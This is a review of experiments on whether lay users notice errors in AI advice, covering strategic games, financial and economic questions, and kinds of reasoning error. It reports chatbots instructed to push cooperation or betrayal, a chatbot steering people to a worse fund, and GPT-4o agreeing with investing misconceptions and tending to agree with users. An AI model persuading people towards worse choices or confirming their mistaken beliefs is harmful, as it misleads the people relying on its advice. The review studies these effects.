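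Park and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust after answering the question about errors. Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the model's verdict (0.82) and negatively with flagging an error (−0.45). The negative correlation doesn't establish that low trust is a sign of detection, because flagging an error may itself have lowered the rating that followed. A suspicious reader who flags a sound argument will also report low trust, so the rating can't be used to tell her from one who found a real mistake.

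Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In one of Cohen and colleagues' puzzle studies, 27 people first saw the AI's answer and then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

### How far laboratory results apply to ordinary use

Researchers who plant errors know exactly where each one is, and can compare the flawed argument with a sound version. But they also choose which kinds of error people see, and that choice affects the share of errors people catch overall. Park and colleagues' readers flagged 39% of the missing steps and 69% of the contradictions. Some studies also simulate the adviser, including seven of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review.

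Natural errors avoid this problem but tend to occur on hard questions, so a user who rejected the model's answer whenever a question looked difficult would seem to be good at spotting errors. Something like this may have happened in the game-theory course, where students declined to adopt correct answers more often on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.

In some experiments, researchers tell a model which answer to argue for. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers to a question, one of which was false. Palod and colleagues had a second model defend DeepSeek R1's answers, including the wrong ones. Arguments written to defend a false answer may lack the signs that an accidental mistake can leave in a model's working, such as a misread rule or a sum that doesn't add up, so these experiments may underestimate how well people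 catch ordinary errors.

The share of wrong answers also affects the results. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong on purpose, because a participant who trusts everything looks competent when the model is nearly always right. Cohen and colleagues made 40% wrong in their main comparisons by choosing suitable questions. Akimitsu's models were wrong about as often, but on graduate exam problems. When Palod and colleagues' participants saw answers without explanations, 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, and the acceptance rates for right and for wrong answers had each stayed the same, that figure would have been about 9%.

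False alarms become more of a problem when errors are rare. With 10 wrong answers in 100, Group A from the earlier example would flag 42 answers to catch 6 errors, and Group B would flag 13 to catch 4. People might also stop looking for errors they rarely meet, in which case both groups' hit rates would change.

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment for users who cannot check an answer, because participants who can look up the solution don't depend on the explanation being tested. At home, the same people could search the web, use a calculator or ask a second model, so their hit rate in the laboratory may be lower than the one they could achieve with those tools. But participants in the laboratory have to judge every answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom question what they are told unless something prompts them to, so at home, where nobody asks them whether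 the model is right, they may never check.

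## Do people notice bad advice when they play games?

In most experiments on strategic advice, people play a game for money, and researchers record what they do after receiving a recommendation but don't ask them whether the advice is wrong. The results show how much the advice influences people's choices, but researchers have to infer whether the players noticed a flaw.

### A recommended price that was too high

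In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 107 people in Britain play a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. In each of ten rounds, players in groups of three each chose a whole-number price from 10 to 100. The player with the lowest price earned that amount, or split it with anyone who tied, and the others earned nothing. The software shuffled the groups after every round so that players couldn't learn to coordinate with particular rivals.

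The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to charge 10, because at any higher price someone can gain by undercutting. If all three charge 100, for example, each earns about 33, but a player who drops to 99 earns 99. Charging 10 is not a dominant strategy, though, because the best response to two rivals who charge 55 is to charge 54.

The adviser was a program that drew random numbers around an average of 55, not a language model. The researchers told players that the algorithm had learned from past data and sampled its recommendations much as generative AI does. They did not tell players that the recommendations were biased upwards. Some players each received a separate number, some received the same number as the rest of their group, and some received no advice.

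Rebholz and colleagues estimate that players given individual advice set starting prices about 7 points above those of unadvised players, who began at about 31. This difference is only just significant in a one-sided test, and shared advice had no such effect. Prices then fell in both advised groups, levelling off near 20 with individual advice and 17 with shared advice. Unadvised players stayed at around 33 on average, so players advised to charge about 55 ended up charging less than players given no advice. The researchers attribute the unadvised group's high average to a few people who set very high prices to invite cooperation.

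Players never followed the advice closely. Those who got individual advice began roughly 20 points away from their recommendations, and the gap grew. But they saw their group's prices after each round, so a player who had not spotted the bias could still have learned from losing to charge less.

The advice still had some influence. Players with individual advice charged more than the recommended price only 3.6% of the time. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the recommendations across rounds, that figure rose to 10.8%. Players seem to have treated the advice as an upper limit long after they stopped following it.

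A player who sets a high price after such advice has failed to detect an error only if she missed the flaw. She may instead have seen that 55 was too high for a competitive market but expected her rivals to follow similar advice, which would make 54 an excellent price. Or she may have preferred the recommended outcome, since all three sellers earn more on average when prices stay high.

Individual advice was a stronger upper limit than a shared recommendation. If players were mainly reasoning about their rivals' advice, the shared recommendation should have been stronger, because everyone knew exactly what the others had seen. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that people may trust a personal recommendation more or feel that it belongs to them, but they didn't test either idea.

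### Biased advice that made players richer

In their second experiment, Rebholz and colleagues had 129 people play a Cournot game, in which sellers choose quantities instead of prices. They played 25 rounds in fixed groups of three. The market price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each player produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 points per round. If all three cut their output to 16.5, each earns about 817, but any one of them could then earn 1,089 by producing 33.

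After a random first round, the algorithm recommended the best response to what the rivals had produced in the previous round, with a little random noise. For some players, it subtracted 8.25 from that number without telling them. The lower number is an answer error if rivals repeat their previous choices, and a player who followed it would then earn about 68 fewer points per round.

| Advice | Estimated output in the last round | Estimated profit in the last round |
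|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 435 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 591 |
| Individual, biased downwards | 21.5 | 701 |

The players with biased advice earned the most, although their lead over those with unbiased individual advice is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Each gained because the others produced less, at the expense of the imaginary customers. A player who understood this might have followed the advice willingly, so low output is not evidence that she missed the error.

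The players also didn't simply copy the number they saw. Their average output was close to 20.6, the level at which the biased algorithm would recommend that all three keep their output the same. But individual players' outputs stayed about 6.5 units away from their recommendations and did not move closer over time. Rebholz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate reactions to the advice from reactions to rivals' behaviour. The recommendation may also have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls people's choices towards it even when it contains no useful information.

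### A chatbot with an agenda

A chatbot can argue for its recommendation, which gives players some reasoning to check. *AI Advice and Cooperation*, a conference presentation by Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), describes a prisoner's dilemma with 500 American adults, 400 of whom could chat with GPT-4o for four minutes before playing once against another person. Players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 7 and the other got 1. Betraying is therefore the dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about the money, and mutual betrayal is the equilibrium.

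The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote cooperation to some players and betrayal to others. Some players knew about this bias. They also knew that their partner's chatbot had the same bias and that their partner knew about it. The cooperation rates below follow from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Chatbot | Players unaware of the bias | Players aware of the bias |
|---|---|---|
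| Promoted cooperation | 79% cooperated | 90% cooperated |
| Promoted betrayal | 54% cooperated | 26% cooperated |

Without a chatbot, 79% of players cooperated.

In one printed exchange, the chatbot that promoted cooperation told a player that cooperating "ensures they maximize their potential earnings". This is a reasoning error, because the highest payoff comes from betraying. The other chatbot recommended betrayal as usually beneficial "regardless of the scenario", a loose statement of the dominance argument. The false argument had no measurable effect on unaware players, while the roughly correct one had a large effect.

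Players may not have seen through the false argument. Most cooperated without any advice, so the chatbot had few people left to persuade. An earlier experiment with the same payoffs, which Aharon and colleagues cite, found a cooperation rate of only 50.6%. Some players also never received the intended advice. About three-quarters asked the chatbot about the game, and just over four-fifths of those got the recommendation it was supposed to give.

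Players who knew the chatbot was biased moved further in the direction it promoted, although Aharon and colleagues had predicted that they would ignore it. If people had complied only because they failed to notice the bias, telling them about it should have weakened the chatbot's effect.

Players' expectations about their partners fit the result better. An informed player knew that her partner was getting the same recommendation, and players' stated beliefs about their partners shifted with the chatbot's bias, whether or not they knew about the bias. These beliefs should not affect the choice of someone who only wants money, but they matter to a player who dislikes betraying a cooperator. Suppose the guilt of betraying a cooperator feels as bad to her as losing 3 points. Cooperating is then her best choice if she thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. A chatbot that lowered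 her estimate from 70% to 40% would change her best choice without misleading her about the payoffs.

The players' answers to unpaid questions also suggested that many wanted to cooperate if their partner did. But the researchers asked about beliefs after the players had chosen, which weakens that evidence. Someone who had just betrayed her partner had a reason to say that she expected betrayal.

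Advice to cooperate is sometimes correct. *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024) compared advice from humans and generative AI in three games, including the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. It reports that both kinds of advice made players more cooperative or generous, but that players preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it. Players who followed either kind of advice in the stag hunt may have been reasoning soundly.

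### Following advice against one's own judgment

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that players followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often led to inefficient outcomes for the players and also affected third parties.

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) describes the design, but it was written while the project was still under way, so details may have changed. Participants played a version of the trust game. One player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner, in which case the experimenters triple it. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. If two people who care only about money play the game once, the partner keeps everything, so in equilibrium the first player hands over nothing.

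With real partners, the best choice depends on how likely they are to return the money. A player who hands over 10 gets back 15 from an honest partner and nothing from a dishonest one, so handing it over is profitable on average only if the chance of a return is above two-thirds. In one round, the first player received advice based on the new partner's past decisions. The researchers labelled this advice as coming from an expert or a generative language model. They compared it with the player's reported intuition and with the choices of people who saw the same history without advice.

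This design rules out some explanations of compliance. Only the first player received advice, so she had no reason to expect her partner to follow a similar recommendation. She might have enjoyed being generous, but she could have enjoyed it equally if the advice had been labelled as an expert's. If the AI label alone makes people more compliant, the most likely reason is that they think the AI knows better. A player who complies for this reason has noticed that the advice conflicts with her judgment but has not concluded that it is wrong.

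The effect of the label may be fragile. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis (Voorter, 2026), tested a simplified version on 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24. Each player saw a partner's last three moves and advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or another participant. Players took the advice about four times in ten under either label, and time pressure made no difference. The sample was smaller than the thesis's target of 104, and a fellow participant is a less impressive alternative to ChatGPT than an expert. Still, the result does not support the idea that people generally defer to advice labelled as AI.

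### When the advice is only slightly better than a guess

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move with probability one-third, which no opponent can exploit. Advice can help only if it predicts the opponent's move, and even good predictions will often be wrong.

In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had 88 people play 50 rounds of a game with advice from a program that looked for patterns in their opponent's past moves. The opponents had no advice. The program's errors were real mistakes, not ones planted for the study. Players chose a move, saw the program's recommendation without any reasons, and then kept or changed their choice. Of the full sample of 176, 62% were studying business, economics or information systems, so many were not lay users in the sense used here.

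Players rejected the advice about half the time when it differed from their first choice. Always following the program would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, their score over 50 rounds would have risen from about 47.8 points to 52.3. The players averaged 50.1, roughly what they would have scored by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the program. On these averages, they showed little ability to tell which recommendations to reject.

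Players were more likely to reject the program's next recommendation after following it and losing (33%) than after following it and winning (21%). After rejecting its advice, they were about as likely to reject it again following a draw (56%) as following a win (55%), but less likely following a loss (39%). They were easier on themselves than on the program, which Gill and colleagues interpret as a self-serving double standard.

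Losing a round is a poor sign of bad advice in this game, because even a player who always followed the program would lose about three rounds in ten. The players also could not have examined the program's argument. But the experiment rules out two other reasons for following bad advice, because the opponents had no adviser and the players' only financial goal was to win.

### Expecting a model to play well

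People may accept a model's advice because they expect it to be good at games. The clearest evidence comes from the beauty-contest experiment described earlier, although the models there were opponents, not advisers. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that students guessed lower against ChatGPT and Claude than against other students, and that the share who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

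Eleven students chose 0 against the models, and six of them said they expected the models to reason their way to it. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. The students always faced human opponents first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had more time to think. When the researchers left out the session in which the human version came before everything else, the difference in average guesses was no longer statistically significant.

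Both models actually chose 50, so any lower number, including 0, would have beaten them. Overestimating the models therefore did not hurt the students' results.

A user who expects a model to reason its way to the equilibrium may see little need to check its advice. But nobody in this experiment received advice, so it offers only a possible reason for deference. The same expectation could also make a careful user more sceptical, because the equilibrium is a poor guess against ordinary people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, a much more recent model. People initially cooperated with it about as much as they do with each other. Cooperation can benefit a player in a repeated game, so this is not a sign of misplaced trust either.

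### Why did they follow the advice?

To find out why people follow bad advice, researchers need to know what the players believed and wanted as well as what they did. Several changes to these experiments would help.

| Change to the experiment | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ask players which action would earn them most, before they choose | Whether they missed the flaw |
| Pay players for predicting the others' choices correctly, before they choose | Whether they expected others to follow similar advice |
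| Replace the other players with programs whose moves are known | Whether people follow the advice when they don't have to guess what others will do or care about their earnings |
| Give the same advice under different labels | Whether trust in the adviser matters, since the recommended outcome stays the same |

Asking people which action pays best, like asking them for a verdict, may prompt them to look for errors.

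In one task, Barak and Costa-Gomes gave students no advice but showed them the numbers that eight programmed opponents had chosen and let them use a calculator. Of the 72 students, 59 found the best response. Only 16 chose 0 in at least one of the two-player games, where it is the dominant strategy. Most could do the arithmetic when they knew what everyone else had chosen, but few recognised a dominant strategy without that help. Many would probably have missed a flaw in advice on the two-player game.

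People can also follow bad advice when the outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot could steer people towards an investment fund that was strictly worse than the alternative. Expectations about other players can't explain why people followed the advice, and preferences are unlikely to, since the recommended fund offered no advantage. Some people may have missed the flaw, and others may have noticed something odd but trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

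### Games nobody seems to have tested

A limited search found no experiment in which a language model advises lay users in a guessing game, an auction or school choice, and none in which lay readers grade a model's game-theoretic argument. Such studies may exist, especially on the last two topics, which the search barely covered.

There is slightly more evidence on bargaining. Gill and colleagues describe an experiment by Erlei and others with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. An algorithm helped proposers by encouraging fairer offers, although proposers gave its advice too little weight. Because the advice was useful, we can't tell from this experiment whether people would recognise harmful advice.

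Auctions would be a good first test of whether people notice bad advice. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, so a player has no reason to follow advice to bid less, whatever she expects her rivals to bid. School choice would also work, because under some admission rules parents can do no better than to rank schools in their true order of preference. In either setting, researchers could show people a model's recommendation and its argument, ask them to mark any false step, and then let them act on their own judgment.

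## Do people notice bad advice on economic and financial questions?

People who ask about savings or economic policy usually don't have to guess what rivals will do, so when they follow bad advice, it is easier to tell that they missed an error. But most people already have views on trade, taxes and the stock market, even if they never studied them, and those views affect which advice they believe.

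### Choosing the adviser who agrees

The clearest demonstration comes from an experiment without a language model, reported in *The Expert and the Charlatan* by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues. In 2019 and early 2020, 272 students at two British universities answered eleven multiple-choice questions on economic policy. To establish the right answers, the researchers polled academic economists and kept questions on which at least 70% agreed. Agreement on one question later fell to 66% when they added economists from American universities.

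After answering each question, students saw the answers of two computerised advisers, which gave no reasons. One was right 85% of the time on average, or 70% in some sessions. The other always gave the most popular answer among 73 Greek volunteers, which was right on six of the eleven questions. On one of the five questions it got wrong, 53 volunteers had chosen an answer that only one of 35 economists picked.

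The students knew how accurate each adviser was, but not which was which. After reviewing all the answers, they picked one adviser to answer the eleven questions for them. Each right answer from that adviser earned them 80p, compared with 20p for each one they had given themselves. The accurate adviser would therefore earn a student about £7.50 on average, and the popular one £4.80. (At one of the universities, students collected points but no cash.)

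In the first experiment, 15% of the 69 students chose the accurate adviser. In a second experiment, the researchers explained to 203 students how the popular adviser picked its answers, and 28% chose the accurate one. That difference is not statistically significant, and both figures are below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

More than a third of the students came from economics and so weren't lay users. Students who had taken university economics courses answered slightly more questions correctly themselves but were not measurably better at picking the adviser.

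### Why agreement was a bad sign

Most students chose the adviser who agreed with them more often. In the first experiment, this was a reasonable rule. If a student's own answers are better than guesses and she knows nothing about how the advisers work, the more accurate adviser should agree with her more often.

In the second experiment, it was usually a mistake. Students knew that an average of 63% of the Greek volunteers had given the popular adviser's answer, so a typical student could expect to agree with that adviser about 63% of the time. Her expected agreement with the accurate adviser was lower:

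expected agreement = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h) ÷ 3

Here p is the share of questions the student answers correctly and h is the adviser's accuracy. The first term covers questions both get right, and the second covers questions where both choose the same one of the three wrong answers. If the student is right 47% of the time and the adviser 85%, this gives 0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3, or about 43%.

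A student should have picked the adviser who agreed with her less often, unless she thought she had done very well. Alysandratos and colleagues put the threshold at seven right answers out of eleven, although their formula gives eight. In the second experiment, 134 students believed they had six or fewer right. Of these, 99 had agreed more often with the popular adviser, and only 23 of the 99 chose the accurate one.

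Some students may not have realized that the popular adviser copied the answers of people like them. The researchers also can't rule out that others enjoyed believing the better adviser thought as they did. Students who chose the popular adviser were on average 66% confident that they had picked the accurate one, compared with 60% for students who actually had.

A lay user who asks two chatbots the same question and keeps the answer that sounds right is following a similar rule. But she would usually see an argument as well, and a good argument for an unfamiliar answer might have changed some students' minds. The experiment measured which adviser people trusted overall, not whether they could spot the error in a particular answer.

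### Slow learning from feedback

In the last stage, the students' chosen advisers answered the questions again, for 40p per right answer. After each question, students learned the right answer and could switch advisers. By the end, only 46% of students in the first experiment and 52% in the second had settled on the accurate adviser.

Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that between 69% and 75% of students would have chosen the accurate adviser if they had updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. The figure is below 100% because the accurate adviser made mistakes at random, and in some sessions it did no better than the popular one. Without those sessions, the prediction rises to between 90% and 100%, but only about 60% of students chose the accurate adviser.

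A simpler model fits the students' behaviour better. Each adviser earns a point for every right answer, a small bonus for being right on the latest question, and a head start if the student chose it at the beginning. The student then follows the adviser with more points. When the size of the head start is fitted separately for each student, the model matches about 84% of choices, compared with 51% and 56% for the two versions of probabilistic updating. Part of that advantage comes from the separate fitting, since the match falls to 73% when the head start is the same for all students.

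The researchers say the typical head start is worth about six questions, but the weights they print run from 0 to 1. Taken literally, those weights would make it worth at most one right answer, so its size is unclear. About half the students switched fairly quickly, and a few never did. People would learn even more slowly outside the laboratory, because economists need decades to measure the effects of a minimum-wage reform properly, as Alysandratos and colleagues point out.

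### Exam answers from an early chatbot

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) tested whether people respond differently to right and wrong answers from a language model. The 118 participants, mostly business students at Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in total, on 25 topics. For each question, they divided their confidence among the four options, saw the model's answer, and then revised. Some also saw the model's reasons for its answer. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It was right 64% of the time, and its wrong answers were real mistakes rather than errors planted for the study.

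Zhang used these changes in confidence to calculate how much weight students gave the advice. A student who goes from 20% to 60% confidence in the recommended answer has moved halfway to full confidence, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.34. Students gave right advice only 0.013 more weight than wrong advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This comparison can hide some ability to detect errors. Suppose a student always ends up 80% confident in the recommended answer. If she began at 60%, her weight on the advice is 0.5, but if she began at 20%, it is 0.75. Students tend to begin with more confidence in right answers, so their measured weight on right advice can be lower even when they end up equally confident in it.

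After adjusting for initial confidence, Zhang found that students gave right advice about 0.05 more weight than wrong advice. The gap was about 0.07 among students who saw the model's reasons and about 0.02, which was not statistically significant, among those who didn't. Zhang had not planned these analyses, and even the largest gap is small next to the average weight of 0.34. The students distinguished somewhat between right and wrong advice, but they still gave wrong advice much of the weight they gave right advice.

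Of the 688 questions in the pool, 66 were on macroeconomics or microeconomics. Zhang's comparisons of right and wrong advice combine all the subjects, so they don't show how well students detected errors in economics. Economics was also one of the subjects the students felt most comfortable with. They put about 0.06 more weight on advice in subjects they were uncomfortable with, where their own first answers were less accurate. Lay users probably approach economics questions as these students approached unfamiliar subjects, relying more on advice they are less able to check.

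Students were also often wrong to reject the advice. When they gave the model's answer at most a 10% chance of being right, it was right 42% of the time.

### An adviser that misunderstood its client

Later experiments have replaced exam questions with conversations, in which a model can also go wrong by misunderstanding what the user wants. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied this with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, and 60 participants recruited at a university. Each participant played an imaginary investor described in a short story. One investor, for example, wanted stable returns from established companies that pay regular dividends.

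The model asked about the investor's preferences until it determined that it had enough information. The participant then discussed four shares with the model, one at a time, and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored each share by how many of the investor's three main preferences it met.

For two of the three investors, the model identified about 80% of the preferences, close to a human adviser's rate. For the third, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies, it identified 53%, compared with the human's 89%. Some of these failures occurred because participants confused growth shares (in companies expected to expand quickly) with value shares (which look cheap for what the company is worth). Other participants contradicted themselves, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that participants had not expressed.

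Participants' rankings of the shares depended heavily on whether the model had interpreted each participant correctly. On the scale below, 1 means the same order as the expert's and −1 means the reverse order. Swapping two neighbouring shares in a list of four would give 0.8.

| What the model knew about the investor | Average match with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Preferences from the conversation, all cases | 0.31 |
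| Most preferences recorded correctly | 0.48 |
| Most preferences missed or recorded wrongly | −0.23 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that when a model has the wrong preferences for a person, its advice steers them towards the wrong shares. But a participant who confused growth with value could have given the model the wrong preferences and then, because of the same confusion, ranked the shares badly regardless of its advice. The bottom row is also based on very few people, about eight of 29 judging by the published averages.

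Those 29 participants tried the model with and without the recorded preferences, and rated each version on seven statements, using a scale from 1 to 7. They did not clearly rate the worse adviser lower. On "The advisor understands my needs", the version with their preferences scored 5.72 and the version without them scored 5.76. The only significant difference was on whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed (5.97 against 5.52).

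There is weak evidence that participants noticed the worst failures. The published averages imply that the roughly eight participants whose preferences the model got mostly wrong rated its understanding of their needs at about 5.3, compared with 5.9 among the others. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. Participants were also playing a role, and people investing their own savings might notice sooner that an adviser had misunderstood them.

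The other 31 participants compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 versus 4.89), although their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it (0.12 versus 0.26). The gap in rankings could easily be chance in a group this small, but their preference for the extroverted adviser clearly didn't come from better decisions.

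### Correcting a misconception, or confirming it

A model can also make people's existing beliefs more accurate. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three studies of this using GPT-4o and American adults who worked full-time. The researchers registered their main analyses before collecting the data. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements about investing on a scale from −100 to 100. All ten were common misconceptions, for instance about predicting markets from past performance, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing, and rated it again at the end.

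In the first study, the researchers instructed the model to correct the misconception and gave it finance professors' explanations. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants also discussed with the model. The correction had lasted among participants who came back ten days later. On average, people ended up undecided about the misconception rather than rejecting it.

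The second study compared this treatment with three others.

| What participants did | Average belief, compared with an unrelated task | Share whose belief grew by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 11% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | No clear difference | 20% |
| Discussed the belief with a model that had no instruction to correct it | No clear difference | 28% |
| Talked to a model with instructions to correct it | 49 points lower | 8% |

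Discussing a false belief with a model that had no instruction to correct it strengthened the belief for more than a quarter of participants. One possible reason is that GPT-4o did not consistently recognise the misconceptions. When Ross and colleagues asked it five times whether it agreed with each statement, its answers varied, and on average it agreed with several of the false ones. Some participants may therefore have received a wrong answer and failed to notice. Others may have assumed a belief was reasonable because the model discussed it. The study can't separate these explanations, and newer models may recognise the misconceptions more reliably.

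The two chatbots differed in more than the instruction to correct. Only the correcting model held a conversation of several turns, and the researchers excluded people who sent it fewer than three relevant messages. They kept 76% of that group but at least 95% of every other group. People who stay in a conversation may be easier to persuade, so 49 points is probably too high an estimate for everyone who starts one.

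The third study varied how sophisticated the model's explanations were. Explanations matched to a participant's own level lowered belief by 54 points, while those well below it lowered belief by about 26. Participants also rated the model as less competent when its explanations were too simple, although simple wording doesn't indicate a mistake. The comparison is less certain because, after exclusions, the researchers kept only 44% of the matched group but 80% of the group given simple explanations. People in the second group had rated their own sophistication at least three levels above the explanations they received, so they were not novices.

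These results show that a model can persuade people of something true, but not that people accepted the corrections because they were true. The researchers never instructed the model to argue for a falsehood, though the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment did steer people towards a worse fund. In the first of Ross and colleagues' studies, participants with below-average financial sophistication changed their beliefs more than the others and found the model more credible. These participants would presumably also have the most trouble telling whether the model was wrong.

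### How existing beliefs hide or expose an error

If the owner of the coffee stand already believes that each cup should cover its share of the rent, she will probably accept a model's advice to charge $4.50 and might even object to the best price, $3.50. If she thinks of the rent as a bill she has to pay whatever she charges, she is more likely to ask why the rent affects the price.

We can use the answers that Alysandratos and colleagues collected to calculate how much such beliefs could help or hurt a user who holds the popular opinion on all eleven policy questions and flags any answer that differs from it.

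| Answer she sees | Share she flags as wrong |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 45% (5 of 11 questions) |
| A wrong answer chosen at random | 85% |
| The popular answer, where it is wrong | 0% |

She catches most random errors because they usually conflict with what she believes. She catches all of them on the six questions where popular opinion is right. On the other five, where it is wrong, she misses only the random errors that match her own mistake, but she also rejects the right answer every time. She never catches an error that most people share.

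A hypothetical user who judged advice only by her existing opinions, without reading the arguments, would seem quite perceptive if researchers planted random errors, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. If they planted popular misconceptions, she would do worse than chance. Real users have more varied opinions and read the arguments, so their results would be less extreme. Still, an experiment with random errors could greatly overstate how well people detect mistakes in advice that sounds familiar.

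GPT-4o agreed with several investing misconceptions, which suggests that models make some of the same errors that many people make. A user's beliefs may also influence the answer. Ross and colleagues suspect that models tend to agree with what users tell them unless instructed otherwise, and their participants began by explaining why they found the misconception convincing. Users can also include the mistake in the question, for example by asking "How much should I add to each cup to cover the rent?"

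A user could leave her own view out of the question, or ask the model for the best case against it. Ross and colleagues' results give some support for the second approach, although their model had professors' explanations to draw on. But asking for opposing arguments will also produce arguments against correct beliefs, and these studies didn't test whether people would keep a true belief about money if a model's answer contradicted it.

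## Which errors do people notice, and who notices them?

A user's beliefs can keep her from noticing an error she would otherwise catch, but some errors are harder to notice whatever the user believes. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment by Park and colleagues in which 800 American online workers each checked one explanation of a moral scenario for errors.

### Missing steps are the hardest to see

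GPT-4V, an older model that can interpret images, wrote sound explanations, and the researchers planted an error in many of them. They created an omission by deleting a sentence that mattered to the conclusion and editing the text to hide the gap. They created a contradiction by rewriting such a sentence to negate its original claim. They also invented plausible details that were in neither the picture nor the text of the scenario.

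| Explanation | Readers who said it contained an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, are approximate because each participant judged only one explanation and the rates combine judgments from trusting and suspicious readers.

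Readers can object to a specific sentence when an argument contains a contradiction or an invented detail, but not when it omits a step. Some readers may also have filled the gap themselves and thought the step too obvious to mention. If the step they supplied was true, the omission did them no harm, so the low detection rate doesn't mean that the argument misled everyone who didn't report the gap.

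Models also flag omissions less often than contradictions. When Park and colleagues asked six models the same question, the models flagged 30–68% of the omissions and 70–94% of the contradictions. In a separate check, a model that received only the general question found 31% of the omissions. With definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. When the researchers told it to look for missing premises, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations. They did not test the definitions on people.

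Omissions were also the most common error when GPT-5.2 labelled the six models' unaltered explanations. Their frequency is unclear, because the paper reports omissions in 56–68% of the explanations, but a smaller check found errors of any kind in only 23% of those GPT-5.2 wrote.

### Pricing advice that forgets the rival

Park and colleagues didn't test games or prices, so applying their result to strategic advice is an inference. In that kind of advice, the natural equivalent of a missing step is an argument that leaves out how the other side would respond.

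Suppose the owner of the coffee stand now has a competitor across the street. Both charge $3 and sell 30 cups a day, and a cup costs $1 to make, so each stand earns $60 a day. She asks a model whether to drop her price to $2.50. It replies that the cut will bring her 20 of the rival's customers, so she will sell 50 cups at a profit of $1.50 each and earn $75.

All of this may be true on the first day. But if the rival also drops to $2.50 and the customers go back, she will sell 30 cups and earn $45, which is $15 less than before she cut her price. The advice is wrong only if the rival is likely to respond, and she can't weigh that risk if she doesn't think of it and the model's answer leaves it out.

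The other two kinds of error would be easier to catch here. If the model wrote both that the rival always matches her price and that she would take its customers, she could spot the contradiction by rereading. If it wrote that the rival's lease forbids price changes, she might know that this was false, or could ask. When the advice only leaves out a step, she has no reason to make either check. The advice to guess 0 in a beauty contest also leaves out a step.

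Lay users could find omissions in strategic advice harder to notice than omissions in moral advice. Most people have some experience judging everyday conduct and can supply a missing moral consideration, but they may not know that an argument about pricing needs to address how a rival will respond. A business owner who has been through a price war, however, would probably think of the rival first.

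### People look harder at conclusions they reject

Park and colleagues also varied the verdict. Half of the explanations reached the verdict that human annotators had given the scenario, and half reached the opposite one.

| Explanation | Flagged when the verdict matched the annotators' | Flagged when it was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
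| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Readers agreed far more with the annotators' verdicts than with the opposite ones. Their average agreement on a 1-to-7 scale was 5.86 after a sound explanation for the annotators' verdict and 2.54 after one for the opposite verdict. When readers disliked the conclusion, they flagged more errors but also more sound reasoning. The extra errors they caught seem to reflect suspicion rather than closer reading, because d′, a measure of how well readers told errors from sound reasoning, fell for all three kinds of error. For missing steps, it fell from about 1.26 to 0.56.

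Those values are rough. The 4% would be about four people if the groups were equal in size. An explanation that argues for the wrong verdict may also contain a real mistake that nobody planted, so some of the 27% may have been right to object.

Across the study, people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to flag an error (the correlation was −0.29, compared with −0.45 for trust). As with trust, the correlation alone can't show whether the agreement or the flagging came first. But the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, so the higher flag rates in the right-hand column were caused by the verdict or by the argument needed to defend it.

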